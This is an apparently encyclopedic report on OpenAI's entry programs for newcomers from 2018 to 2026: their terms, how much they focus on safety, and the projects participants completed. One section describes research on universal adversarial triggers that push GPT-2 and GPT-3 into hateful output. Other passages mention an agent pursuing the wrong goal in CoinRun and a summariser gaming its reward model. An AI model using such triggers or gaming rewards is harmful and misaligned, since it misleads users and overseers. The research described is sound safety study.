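# OpenAI's entry programs: Scholars, Residency and superalignment fellowships

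## OpenAI and its programs for newcomers, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has launched five programs since 2018 to bring newcomers into artificial intelligence research. It began OpenAI Scholars and OpenAI Fellows in 2018, replaced both with the OpenAI Residency in 2022, and added the Superalignment Fellowship in December 2023 and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship in 2026. None required a doctorate in machine learning. Some participants studied at home on a stipend, some took a job at OpenAI, and others did their own research with OpenAI funding. The programs also differ in how much they focus on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm.

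### The company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founders wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return, and OpenAI (2015) announced that donors had committed $1 billion. By March 2019 its leaders had decided it would need billions more for computing power and staff. They set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). The new company had about 100 employees working on AI capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept what OpenAI called its educational programs, including Scholars and Fellows.

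In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, according to board chair Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The Foundation held 26% of the shares according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and Fortune (2025) reported a 27% stake for Microsoft. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff by March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000. The company filed to go public that June, having valued itself at $852 billion in March, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). It has since moved the sale to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Six Fellows, a noticeable addition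 when OpenAI had 100 staff, would be a tiny one to a staff of 4,500.

### Deep learning, alignment and safety

Most of OpenAI's research uses deep learning. Programmers build a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical structure, and a computer tunes it on data until it performs a task well, so they don't have to write out the rules for the task. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Deep reinforcement learning combines the two, and it was one of OpenAI's main subjects in 2018. Training and testing such systems takes a great deal of computing power, which people in the field call compute.

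Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. It is one part of AI safety, which covers all work whose stated aim is to prevent harm or misbehaviour by AI systems, including work against misuse and the evaluation of models for dangerous abilities. The dangers listed in OpenAI's 2019 announcement included machines that pursue goals their operator had specified badly, which is an alignment problem, and malicious people who subvert a system already in use, which is a misuse problem. AI safety has no fixed boundary. For the Safety Fellowship, OpenAI (2026) invited work on ethics and on methods that protect privacy, alongside the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

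Superalignment is OpenAI's name for aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and for the team it formed in 2023 to work on the problem and later dissolved. The usual method of alignment at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This depends on people being able to judge the answers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which launched a $10 million grant program with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether that code was safe to run, so human approval would no longer be a sound signal to train on.

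### Getting into the field around 2018

Around 2018, people without academic training in machine learning had few ways to start doing this research. Internships mostly suited people already on the academic path. For summer 2019, OpenAI wanted interns who were in the last year of a degree and had a strong scientific record, ideally with first-author papers. An experienced programmer or a physicist who wanted to change fields had no such record.

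Career changers could apply for residencies, which are paid training posts at research laboratories, or for OpenAI's own Fellows program. When it launched Scholars, OpenAI (2018) explained that these routes required a longer commitment and some machine learning experience, even though people applied to them to gain experience. Many applicants would also have had to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, which people with families could not always do. OpenAI also called it "a common myth" that working in AI takes a PhD, and said that many of its own employees had none. Its decision to address the myth suggests that many potential applicants believed it.

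Christine McLeavey, a Scholar in 2018, studied alone for a year with online courses before the program, she recalled in a statement that OpenAI published when it announced the Residency. On the website of its free course *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2018), which teaches deep reinforcement learning, OpenAI wrote that one of the questions it heard most often was "If I want to contribute to AI safety, how do I get started?" OpenAI also held a workshop at the company to accompany the course and planned another with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

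Others in the field also thought the usual path was longer than necessary. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the practitioners Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler both expected that other people could copy Ziegler's unusual route into machine learning work.

By OpenAI's count, more than 700 people applied for the eight Scholars places in 2018, or roughly 90 for each place. OpenAI (2019) chose the next eight scholars from 550 applicants, or roughly 70 for each place. These figures measure only interest, since OpenAI did not say how many of the rejected applicants could have done the work.

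### The five programs

| Program | Dates | For whom | Length | Were participants employees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Scholars | Applications for four cohorts, 2018 to 2020 | People from groups underrepresented in science and engineering | 3 months at first, later 4 and then 6 | No; they received a monthly stipend |
| OpenAI Fellows | First cohort in 2018 | People moving into AI research from other fields | 6 months | OpenAI's calls for applicants did not say; pay was at the level of an internship |
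| OpenAI Residency | First cohort in April 2022 | Researchers and engineers from other fields | 6 months | Yes, on a salary |
| Superalignment Fellowship | Announced in December 2023 | Graduate students | 1 year | No; they received a $150,000 award |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Researchers, engineers and practitioners outside OpenAI | About 5 months | No; they receive a monthly stipend |

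Scholars could study remotely, with a mentor and their own project to complete. OpenAI lengthened the program over time. The first two cohorts had three months (OpenAI, 2018), and the 2020 cohort had four (OpenAI, 2019). For the last cohort, the company offered six months and ten places, according to *OpenAI Scholars Program*, a copy of the call on the forum Elpha. Fellows worked inside OpenAI's research teams. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) described a paid apprenticeship with two months of curriculum, then four months on a research project under a mentor.

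OpenAI hires residents as full-time employees. The pay package in its *Residency 2026* job posting, now closed, includes equity and health insurance. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) put the salary at an annual rate of $210,000.

The Superalignment Fellowship was a $150,000 grant for graduate students, who stayed at their universities and did alignment research of their own choosing. Half of the money was a stipend, and the other half was for compute and other research costs. OpenAI told applicants that it hoped to pay the research half directly to the student as well in most cases, so that the student rather than the university would decide how to use it. In return, OpenAI asked for a short email every quarter and public results at the end.

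Safety Fellows are outsiders too, though they have closer contact with the company. They have OpenAI mentors and may use a workspace at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, but they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

The programs' names are confusing. An OpenAI Fellow in 2018 was an apprentice on one of the company's teams, while a Superalignment Fellow was a student with a grant who may never have visited its offices.

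### Four tests of safety focus

Four factors help determine how much a program was about AI safety: OpenAI's stated purpose, its selection criteria, the work participants did, and where they went afterwards.

A program's stated purpose counts as safety only where OpenAI named a harm or misbehaviour the program should help prevent. General statements of good intent don't count, because the company attaches them to nearly everything it does. For example, the 2026 Residency posting ends with a paragraph about the company that calls for building AI with safety and human needs at its core, which could appear in an advertisement for any job there.

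OpenAI did not require applicants for the Superalignment Fellowship to have experience in alignment, but it advised them to explain why their plans mattered for the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The company was selecting by topic rather than by record. A program meant to enlarge a field more or less has to do this, since a call limited to experienced safety researchers would bring in nobody new.

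The work done is the most direct test, but applying it takes some judgement because much research serves more than one purpose. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, was one of the directions OpenAI wanted to fund with the Superalignment Fast Grants, but an engineer may do very similar work to find out why a model performs badly. The fairest rule is to go by the researcher's stated aim for the project, although researchers seeking money from a safety program have a reason to describe their work as safety.

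Participants' later careers show whether a program added anyone to the field for longer than it lasted. Constellation, which runs the *Astra Fellowship* for safety researchers, reports that over 80% of the fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That figure is useful for comparison, but Constellation was counting its own alumni, and people who apply for a safety fellowship may already have been heading for safety jobs. To find the program's effect, one would need to know what became of similar applicants who did not get a place.

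A program can pass one of these tests and fail another because different people decide each outcome at different times. Managers write down the program's purpose before anyone applies. Selectors then choose among the applicants, who may have their own reasons for applying. Newcomers and their mentors settle on projects later, and after the program the newcomers take whichever available jobs appeal to them. For example, a physicist might answer a call for applicants that does not mention safety, be paired with a mentor who works on alignment, and stay in the subject for years. A graduate student might win an alignment grant, publish a good paper on alignment, and then join a team that builds products.

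### The evidence

The evidence on the programs consists of OpenAI's published terms, the projects that Scholars and Fellows completed, figures on hiring and later careers, the terms of the Superalignment grants and the papers they funded, and press reports on the safety leaders who left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI wrote most of it. Exceptions include Fortune's article on the Residency and The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), which discusses the company's announcement alongside an investigation by Ronan Farrow in The New Yorker.

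OpenAI's own account is good evidence on pay, length and eligibility, since applicants would soon have noticed a mistake. Its judgments of how well a program went are more doubtful. Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, wrote that each member of the first Fellows cohort had gone from "machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor" in six months. OpenAI (2019) used the same words about the second cohort. But in March 2018 OpenAI had listed the Fellows program among those that required some machine learning experience, so "beginner" probably exaggerates the Fellows' progress. The three statements from former participants that OpenAI published when it announced the Residency have a similar slant, since all came from people who worked at the company or were about to return to it.

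## The Scholars and Fellows programs: what OpenAI offered and asked

OpenAI announced the Scholars program on 6 March 2018 and accepted applications until the end of that month. It already offered the Fellows program, which took people who had progressed further on their own. The announcements and job postings for the two programs are better evidence of what OpenAI intended and promised than of how the programs ran, because OpenAI wrote most of them before a cohort had started.

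### The first Scholars

OpenAI offered six to ten people a stipend of $7,500 a month for three months, or $22,500 per person. Each Scholar also received $25,000 in credits to rent computers from Amazon Web Services. Without the credits, someone studying at home would have had to pay for computing power or run only very small experiments.

Each Scholar had a mentor from OpenAI or elsewhere in the field. OpenAI promised that the mentor would spend at least an hour a week with the Scholar by video call, answer questions by chat and email, and help the Scholar design and carry out a project. The Scholars and mentors shared a group chat, and Scholars in the San Francisco Bay Area could have a desk at OpenAI's office.

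In return, Scholars had to study deep learning full-time, finish a project and publish its code. They also had to write a weekly blog post about what they had learned, which materials had helped and what still puzzled them. OpenAI hoped the posts would encourage others to study deep learning. The posts were its main way of reaching people beyond the few Scholars it could pay.

Applicants had to belong to a group underrepresented in science and engineering, have permission to work in the United States, and live in a US time zone. They had to be comfortable programming in Python, which they would use throughout. OpenAI also linked to one article on calculus and one on linear algebra, and asked applicants to understand both, brushing up if necessary. A beginner in deep learning needs these two branches of mathematics first. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying tables of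 numbers, which is linear algebra, and training uses calculus to work out how to change those numbers to reduce the network's errors. OpenAI did not ask for a degree or machine learning experience.

OpenAI chose among eligible applicants by three criteria. For the first, "impact on you", it considered why the grant and the mentor would help the applicant achieve something otherwise out of reach. The second was self-motivation and communication, because OpenAI wanted people who would work hard and inspire others to learn. The third was technical skill, because a Scholar with a stronger background could spend more of the three months on deep learning itself. The first and third criteria can favor different applicants, since a person with few other ways into the field gains the most from a place, while a well-trained engineer, who probably has other options, can make faster use of it.

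OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the criteria. When it introduced the first eight Scholars, it wrote that it had reviewed more than 700 applications against a standardized list of criteria and picked people with technical aptitude, interesting personal stories and initiative. It did not mention how much they had needed the program. One of the eight had studied physics at Princeton and played chamber music professionally, another was a Navajo painter and software developer, and a third was a former ballerina who had become a business reporter. Six were women, according to Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI*. Nadja Rhodes, a software developer at Microsoft, had applied unsuccessfully to several companies' AI residencies before OpenAI took her, which makes her a good example of the impact criterion.

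Rhodes (2018) described the summer in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*. Each Scholar began by writing a syllabus for their own 13 weeks. She chose language processing, while some of the others chose reinforcement learning or surveyed deep learning as a whole. Nearly everyone planned too much and had to adjust along the way. She warned future applicants that the program was "quite unstructured" and that they should expect "mild chaos at times". She also thought OpenAI could do more to prepare Scholars for the job market. The announcement mentioned the weekly call, but not that Scholars would design most of the course themselves. Rhodes was only one of eight Scholars, but she called the summer worthwhile and encouraged others to apply, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the disorder.

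In September 2018 OpenAI promised a case study of the first cohort to help other organisations start similar programs. The study might have provided better evidence, but OpenAI did not mention it in any of its later calls for Scholars.

### How the terms changed

OpenAI opened applications three more times, and the Scholars' pay and the length of the program both grew.

| Program dates | Places offered | Scholars who presented final projects | Monthly stipend | Total stipend | Computing power | Promise of a job interview |
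|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 6 to 10 | 8 | $7,500 | $22,500 | $25,000 in Amazon credits | None |
| February to May 2019 | 6 to 10 | 8 | $7,500 | $22,500 | $25,000 in Amazon credits | Yes, at OpenAI |
| February to June 2020 | 8 | 7 | $8,500 | $34,000 | $25,000 in Microsoft credits | None |
| October 2020 to April 2021 | 10 | 9 | $10,000 | $60,000 | Access to compute, amount not stated | None, but "recruiting support" |

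Only the second cohort was guaranteed an interview. In October 2018 OpenAI told applicants that everyone who completed the program would be interviewed for a full-time job at the company. A year later it left the interview out of its list of benefits, though it still hoped that some Scholars would join and may well have kept interviewing them. It offered the last cohort help getting into the field of machine learning and money to attend one conference, according to a copy of the posting on the job-search site Huntr, *OpenAI Scholars Program*. This help suited the program's stated goal of diversity across the field better than an interview with one employer did.

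In its second call, OpenAI replaced the selection criterion "impact on you" with the ability to build a community, meaning to inspire other people to learn deep learning. In the third and fourth calls it renamed this criterion "leadership abilities". It also moved technical skills from the bottom of the list to the top. From the second cohort onwards, OpenAI no longer gave an applicant's lack of other opportunities as a reason for choosing them, although it still limited the program to underrepresented groups. The 550 applicants OpenAI counted for the 2019 class competed under the new criteria.

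Meanwhile, the entry requirements rose. For the 2020 cohort, OpenAI wanted at least two years' experience in software engineering. In the last call, it added a strong background in mathematics, experience running an independent project, and an online deep learning course completed before the program started. It kept the words "no machine learning experience required" in the same list.

These rules probably changed who got in less than one would expect. OpenAI had described even the first cohort as experienced software developers. Before her summer as a Scholar, Rhodes had taken fast.ai's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, one of the two courses that OpenAI named in 2020. Christine McLeavey, from the same cohort, had spent her year of private study on courses from fast.ai and deeplearning.ai. OpenAI was largely writing down what successful applicants had done anyway. The rules mattered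 more to people deciding whether to apply. A nurse who could program a little was eligible in 2018 but would have fallen well short of the 2020 requirements.

In an information session that OpenAI (2025) posted on its forum, Jacqueline Hehir, who runs the Residency, recalled Scholars as a program for people "actively pursuing PhDs or higher degree programs". But in its calls for applicants, OpenAI asked for full-time study of deep learning and called the need for a PhD a myth. The calls are better evidence, since Hehir seems to have joined the company after the last Scholars had finished.

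### Diversity as the purpose

OpenAI gave the same reason for the program in all four calls. It wrote in 2018 that diversity "is core to AI having a positive effect on the world" and that future advanced AI systems would need it to benefit everyone. After the first cohort had finished, OpenAI made the stronger claim that AI would benefit everyone only if the field had better representation. It did not explain in either place how a more diverse field would lead to AI that benefits everyone.

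One possible explanation is that people from different groups notice different faults. Synced's article on the first cohort cited a study of commercial facial recognition systems, which were right for about 65 to 80% of dark-skinned women and 99.6% of light-skinned men. A team with dark-skinned women on it might have caught that sooner. Another explanation is that AI research pays well and carries influence, so opening it to more people spreads the benefits of AI directly, even if the systems turn out no different. Larissa Schiavo, who led the program, gave Synced a reason of this second kind, suggesting that people of color were more likely to become engineers than to spend five years on a PhD, while machine learning had drawn mostly on people with academic training.

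Judged by its stated purpose, the first test of safety focus, the Scholars program does not count as a safety program. In its four calls, OpenAI never named a harm or misbehaviour that Scholars should help prevent. The last call includes the sentence "We're building safe Artificial General Intelligence", but only in a general paragraph about the company. OpenAI did not ask Scholars to work on bias, which many people count as a safety problem. Those people could argue that a program for diversity serves safety indirectly, but OpenAI did not make that argument in the calls.

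The second test, selection, has the same result. OpenAI listed technical skill, self-motivation and, depending on the year, need, community building or leadership as criteria. An interest in safety did not count toward any of them. The application form may have included a question about safety, but nothing in the announcements suggests it did.

Still, Scholars chose their own subjects, so they could work on safety. Pamela Mishkin, who joined the third cohort after working between the public and private sectors, began her four months with a plan to study the "potential pitfalls and hazards" of AI systems. In *Getting Started @OpenAI*, Mishkin (2020) said she would concentrate on how people define and build safe language models. She also connected the program's focus on underrepresented groups to the harm done by biased models that teams without diversity had built and assessed, a connection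 OpenAI had not made. She intended to read about measures of disinformation and fairness, and about humor, because she had once wanted to write comedy. The focus on safety was her own choice, and several other Scholars with the same stipend and terms worked on music or robots.

### The Fellows program and the internships

The Fellows program was for people who wanted to become AI researchers and had already started teaching themselves. In the May 2018 call, Schiavo and colleagues offered up to six places and asked applicants to show their interest through past projects or substantial self-study. They told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead. The pay matched that of selective software internships in the Bay Area.

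During the two months of curriculum, Fellows also learned about research at OpenAI and wrote a proposal for the project they would work on for the other four. The call gave three example topics: robotics, generative models (systems that produce new material such as images or text), and reinforcement learning with several agents in one environment. Fellows had a curriculum, colleagues and a research team from the start, whereas Scholars had to plan most of their course alone.

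OpenAI hoped that some Scholars would join the company, but for the Fellows program it gave priority to applicants who could stay on full-time afterwards. It did not reserve Fellows places for underrepresented groups. For the cohort starting in February 2019, it listed "diverse backgrounds" as a criterion, but by this OpenAI meant fields of study, such as genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science. It now also looked for experience of research projects.

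OpenAI later named McLeavey and Jonathan Ward as former Scholars who had also been Fellows, so the Scholars program could lead to the Fellows program, though OpenAI never advertised them as a sequence. The first two Fellows cohorts had six members each. In May 2019 OpenAI was reviewing applications for another round, due to start that July.

OpenAI advertised its summer 2019 internships together with the February Fellows cohort. The internships were for people whose publications and code already showed that they could do research, while the Fellows program was for people who had yet to show this in AI. Interns came for three months from May 2019, did their own research and contributed to large projects such as the robotics work. They had to be free to take a job within a year of finishing. Candidates who applied by 2 November 2018 could get an early decision by 21 December.

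OpenAI did not mention safety as a purpose, a topic or a criterion in its calls for Fellows or interns. The list of topics for Fellows ended with "and others", so a Fellow could presumably have joined a safety team. But on the published terms, the Fellows program does no better than Scholars on the first two tests, and its calls lacked even a general statement about benefiting everyone.

### *Spinning Up in Deep RL*

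In November 2018 OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course that included material on safety, and built it into the 2019 curriculum for both programs. The idea came from watching Scholars and Fellows, who, OpenAI wrote, had shown that people with little or no machine learning experience could learn quickly with the right guidance.

On the course's website, OpenAI wrote that it expected deep learning, and deep reinforcement learning in particular, to play a central part in powerful AI. Safety methods would have to work with these techniques, it argued, so people who wanted to contribute to safety should learn the techniques first. Deep reinforcement learning was hard to learn because it had no standard textbook, papers often left out design details that an algorithm needed to work, and public code libraries were written for researchers who already knew the subject.

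OpenAI therefore supplied a short introduction, a reading list, exercises and deliberately simple code for six algorithms. The most basic, vanilla policy gradient, makes high-scoring actions more likely. The other five are more elaborate, and the simple code lets a student compare them.

The course also includes an essay, *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, in which Achiam (2018) told beginners to write the main algorithms themselves, starting with the simplest. Most take only a few hundred lines of code. Faulty code in this field usually runs without an error message, and the only symptom is an agent that never learns. Achiam recommended testing code on easy tasks first, with each test ideally taking less than five minutes. He thought improving an existing method was the most accessible first research project, though the improvement might fail and leave the newcomer with nothing to try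 next. He also insisted on repeating each experiment with at least three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run, because luck alone can make one method look better than another.

Most of this is general research training. Safety is the tenth of 13 headings in OpenAI's *Key Papers in Deep RL*, the course's reading list. In his essay, Achiam suggests eight research topics, none of them safety, though he ends by recommending a guide to machine learning engineering for AI safety by Catherine Olsson and 80,000 Hours. Achiam was a research scientist on OpenAI's safety team, according to OpenAI, and had published on safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage.

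Safety had a larger place at OpenAI's workshop on 2 February 2019. More than 500 people applied, about 90 came to the office and nearly 300 followed online. Dario Amodei, then head of the safety team, gave one of the three morning talks. According to OpenAI's summary, he said the central problem is that it is hard to specify correctly what an agent should do, and a powerful agent with badly chosen incentives could be dangerous. He also described work with the AI laboratory DeepMind in which a system learns its goals from people's preferences, so that nobody has to write the goals down. That research requires a command of reinforcement learning, and it is the best support for OpenAI's claim that safety researchers should study the subject.

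The same skills are just as useful for making a robot hand more dexterous, the subject of another talk that morning. OpenAI also invited job applications through both the course and the workshop. Unlike the calls for Scholars and Fellows, the course had a stated safety purpose, but a student could complete most of it and learn little about safety.

OpenAI used the workshop to test a way to teach more people. It could easily share a curriculum, but it did not know how to mentor many newcomers and guide their projects. Participants praised the one-to-one help, and OpenAI judged that the format suited mentoring. But many didn't know what to work on in the afternoon or ran out of time, and OpenAI concluded that one day was too short for projects. It updated the course in January 2020 and has only maintained it since. When it replaced Scholars and Fellows with the Residency in 2022, it moved away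 from curriculum-based learning and had newcomers work on its teams' active projects.

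## What the Scholars and Fellows worked on

OpenAI did not make safety a purpose or a selection criterion of either program. Scholars and Fellows who worked on safety did so because they, their mentors or their research teams wanted to. The four Scholars cohorts and the first two Fellows cohorts completed 44 projects. Of the 31 whose subjects are clear enough to sort, two were directly about safety and four were about closely related topics. The other 25 covered subjects such as music, medicine, robotics and the training of language models.

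### How the projects divide

A project counts as direct safety work if the researcher's stated aim was to prevent harm or misbehaviour by AI systems. Whatever its aim, it counts as adjacent if it dealt with interpretability, learning from human feedback, or robustness, which is a model's ability to keep behaving properly when it receives unusual or hostile input. Both safety researchers and engineers who only want a better product need results in these three subjects.

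The remaining projects form one large group, which includes work with an obvious benefit to society. For a 2020 project, for example, Kata Slama tried to predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings. The work could help patients, but it belongs in this group because epilepsy is not a harm that AI causes.

| Cohort | Projects | Direct safety work | Adjacent | Everything else | Not sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
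| Scholars 2018 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Scholars 2019 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Scholars 2020 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Scholars 2021 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Fellows, summer 2018 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fellows, fall 2018 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 44 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 13 |

The 13 unsorted projects all come from cohorts that began in 2018, so the zeros for that year are weak evidence that no one worked on safety. Up to five of the first eight Scholars could have done safety-related projects, because their subjects are unclear. The other three did not. Ifu Aniemeka built what OpenAI called an Intuitive Physics Network, Holly Grimm built an Art Composition Attributes Network, and Nadja Rhodes built *deephypebot* (2018), a program that writes commentary about songs.

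Of all the cohorts, the 2019 Scholars came closest to having no interest in safety. According to OpenAI's list of their projects, Fatma Tarlaci trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and Edgar Barraza compressed language models by having a small one learn from a large one. Jonathan Michaux worked on robots that rarely receive a reward, Elynn Chen on reinforcement learning in medicine, and Helen Ji on detecting sentiment in text. Yuhao Wan studied gamma, the number that sets how much a learning system values later rewards relative to immediate ones. Nancy Otero's project, CREATURE, was about human learning with the help of machine learning.

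Janet Brown's project is the one case adjacent to safety work. She applied activation atlases, visual maps of the features a neural network has learned to detect, to image-generating networks. This is interpretability work, but her title also mentions evaluating the images, so she may have been more interested in picture quality than in safety.

Most of the sorting for 2019 and 2020 is based on titles and OpenAI's one-line descriptions, which rarely include a motive. Chen, for example, might have wanted to stop a medical system from harming patients, which would make her project direct safety work. Counting only projects with an explicit safety motive would exclude Brown's, while counting all work on reliable systems would add several.

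### Attacks on a language model

Pamela Mishkin's 2020 project is the clearest example of direct safety work. A universal adversarial trigger is a short string of words that makes a language model misbehave whatever text comes before it. In *Universal adversarial triggers* (2020), Mishkin compared one to pulling a sister's hair, which would make any sister yell, whereas insulting a particular author might work on one sister but not another.

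Mishkin wanted to know how easily such strings could make a model produce hateful text. She admitted that she had struggled to explain the point of this, since anyone who wants hate speech can get it more easily in other ways. She decided that triggers were mainly useful as a stress test to find faults in a model. A sound model should not respond with hate speech when someone adds a few meaningless words to the end of a Shakespeare play.

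Mishkin started from a 2019 method by Wallace and colleagues that searches for a trigger automatically, trying replacements and keeping those that move the model towards a chosen kind of output. The triggers it found were mostly gibberish, so a person would notice them at once. She tried limiting the search to words that GPT-2 rated as likely, to see whether a trigger could pass for ordinary language.

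She reproduced the earlier results on four tasks, including answering questions and generating text. The triggers also worked on GPT-3, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, though slightly less well. Triggers meant to draw out racist and sexist text often produced homophobic and ableist text too, so defending a model against one kind of abuse would probably not be enough. Triggers about vaccines and Brexit had a milder effect.

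Mishkin gave no figures for any of this, so it is hard to tell how often the attacks succeeded. The project is in the direct column because she had set out to study hazards and how to build safe language models before she settled on triggers, though it could also count as adjacent because it is about robustness.

### CoinRun, from a Fellow to a Scholar

A Fellows project and a Scholars project both involved the video game CoinRun. Karl Cobbe, a Fellow in the first cohort, and four colleagues at OpenAI introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, with Cobbe as lead author. They wanted to know whether a trained agent had learned how to play a game or had only memorised the levels it had practised on.

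Researchers who train a model on labelled examples normally test it on new ones. In reinforcement learning, however, many tested their agents on the same environments they had trained them on. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* compared this to setting an exam with questions the student has already answered. Earlier attempts to fix the problem had used levels from *Sonic the Hedgehog* and computer-generated mazes. Agents that did very well on the Sonic training levels did badly on new ones.

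Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wrote code that generates as many levels of a game as a researcher wants. In each level, the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. OpenAI described the game in *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* as simpler than Sonic but still hard enough to challenge the best algorithms.

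The agents memorised more than one might expect. Even after training on 16,000 levels, they did worse on unfamiliar ones. Deeper networks helped, as did standard techniques from other kinds of machine learning, such as randomly altering the images during training.

This project is in the "everything else" column, but it is a doubtful case because an agent that fails in unfamiliar surroundings could be dangerous outside a game. But nearly all machine learning aims at good performance on new data, and counting CoinRun as robustness would mean counting several other projects too. According to Hall, Yilun Du, another Fellow in the cohort, reported that his energy-based models, which learn to give low scores to realistic data, performed unusually well on data unlike their training set.

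CoinRun later proved useful to safety researchers, though safety was not the stated purpose for which Cobbe's team built it. In the original game, the coin always lies at the end of the level. When safety researchers moved the coin, a trained agent would often run skilfully to the end and ignore it. The agent had kept its abilities but was pursuing the wrong goal. Until then, researchers had mostly discussed this failure in theory.

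In 2020 Jorge Orbay, a Scholar mentored by Cobbe, used the same game in *Quantifying Interpretability of Models Trained on Coinrun*, a project on measuring how interpretable a model is. Interpretability researchers often support a claim with a picture, such as a highlighted patch of the screen that seems to explain why an agent jumped. Such a picture can persuade a reader about one model, but it is a poor way to judge whether one model is easier to understand than another.

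CoinRun suits this problem because it contains only a few kinds of object, so a researcher can check whether some part of the network responds to coins and another part to enemies. *Understanding RL vision*, a separate article on the same game, shows what this work involves. It uses attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a model's output, and applies it to the model's own prediction of how well it would do. It then groups the network's many internal signals into a handful, some of which detect objects in the game. This made it possible to diagnose the model's mistakes and edit the model.

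With a reliable measure of interpretability, developers could compare training methods and choose the one that produces models people can inspect. That would matter for safety, but it would also help with debugging, so Orbay's project counts as adjacent. Alethea Power, from the same cohort, studied how GPT-2 represents grammar. That project also counts as adjacent, though the case is weaker because a researcher could do it purely out of interest in language.

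### MuseNet

Christine McLeavey's MuseNet composes music and has no connection to safety. McLeavey, who also published as Christine Payne, has master's degrees in piano and neuroscience and was a classical pianist before she joined the Scholars and Fellows programs, according to Girl Geek X's *Christine McLeavey*. OpenAI released MuseNet in spring 2019, a few weeks before it announced that the fall 2018 Fellows had finished, so MuseNet was probably her Fellows project. In that announcement, OpenAI listed classical music first among the Fellows' fields of expertise.

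McLeavey asked whether the method behind GPT-2 would work for music. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, without being taught grammar. MuseNet learns the same way from pieces of music. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that can use everything earlier in a sequence to make a prediction. According to *Birth of a Prodigy*, it has 72 layers and extra inputs that help it keep track of musical features over time, which matters because a melody may return after a long gap.

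MuseNet learned to imitate styles from bluegrass to Lady Gaga and could combine them. The public could try it until 12 May, after which OpenAI planned to use their feedback to improve it and eventually release the code. The article judged its grasp of the styles "fair", even though MuseNet had been given no rules of harmony.

MuseNet is a good test of the sorting rule because McLeavey needed the same skills as Mishkin. Both had to understand how a large transformer predicts the next item in a sequence. A project's subject is weak evidence of what its author could do next, and the counts would leave out a Fellow who learned to train transformers on music and later used that skill for safety.

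### Learning from human feedback

OpenAI (2021) listed eight topics for its nine final Scholars, including summarization from human feedback. This fits the work of Jonathan Ward, who studied reward modelling. People cannot score the millions of answers a system produces in training, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains the steps in the company's own research. People compare summaries and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The summarising model then writes about a million summaries, the reward model scores each one, and training adjusts the summarising model to score higher. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original writing, since it might otherwise learn to produce odd text that scores well but that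 people don't like.

The reward model can only be as good as the judgments it learns from. In an earlier project, OpenAI's researchers found that the raters they hired often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average, and the trained models reflected this. For the new project, they hired about 80 people and put much more effort into ensuring the ratings were good.

Reward modelling belongs in the adjacent column because it is equally a method of alignment and a way to make a commercial product more pleasant to use. Later versions of the technique helped produce ChatGPT.

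### Two doubtful cases from 2021

The 2021 row includes a direct safety project because OpenAI named "AI safety" first among the cohort's topics, though it did not say which Scholar worked on it. One candidate is *Feedback loops in opinion formation* (2021), in which a Scholar began with the unusually broad question of how to talk about systems that change human values and opinions through feedback loops. A system that learns from what people write can influence what they write next, and then learn from that too.

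This would have been direct safety work, since gradually changing people's values without their consent is a harm. But the Scholar later added a note that the project had suffered from "scope creep" and had shrunk to training models on data that those same models had produced. *OpenAI Scholars Project* (2021) contains an unfinished review of research on how opinions spread, experiments with this kind of training, and some speculative ideas about "artificial cultures". The experiments deal with a practical problem, as more and more of the text on the internet comes from models, but they have less to do with human values than the original question suggested. Six months was not enough time to answer that question.

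Tyna Eloundou's project is the other candidate. She first trained several expert agents under different constraints, then trained models to copy them. When the data mixes experts who behave differently, the copy may learn a blend that none of them would have chosen. Eloundou built what she called a "somewhat primitive" framework that separates the behaviors so that a user can steer the model towards one of them.

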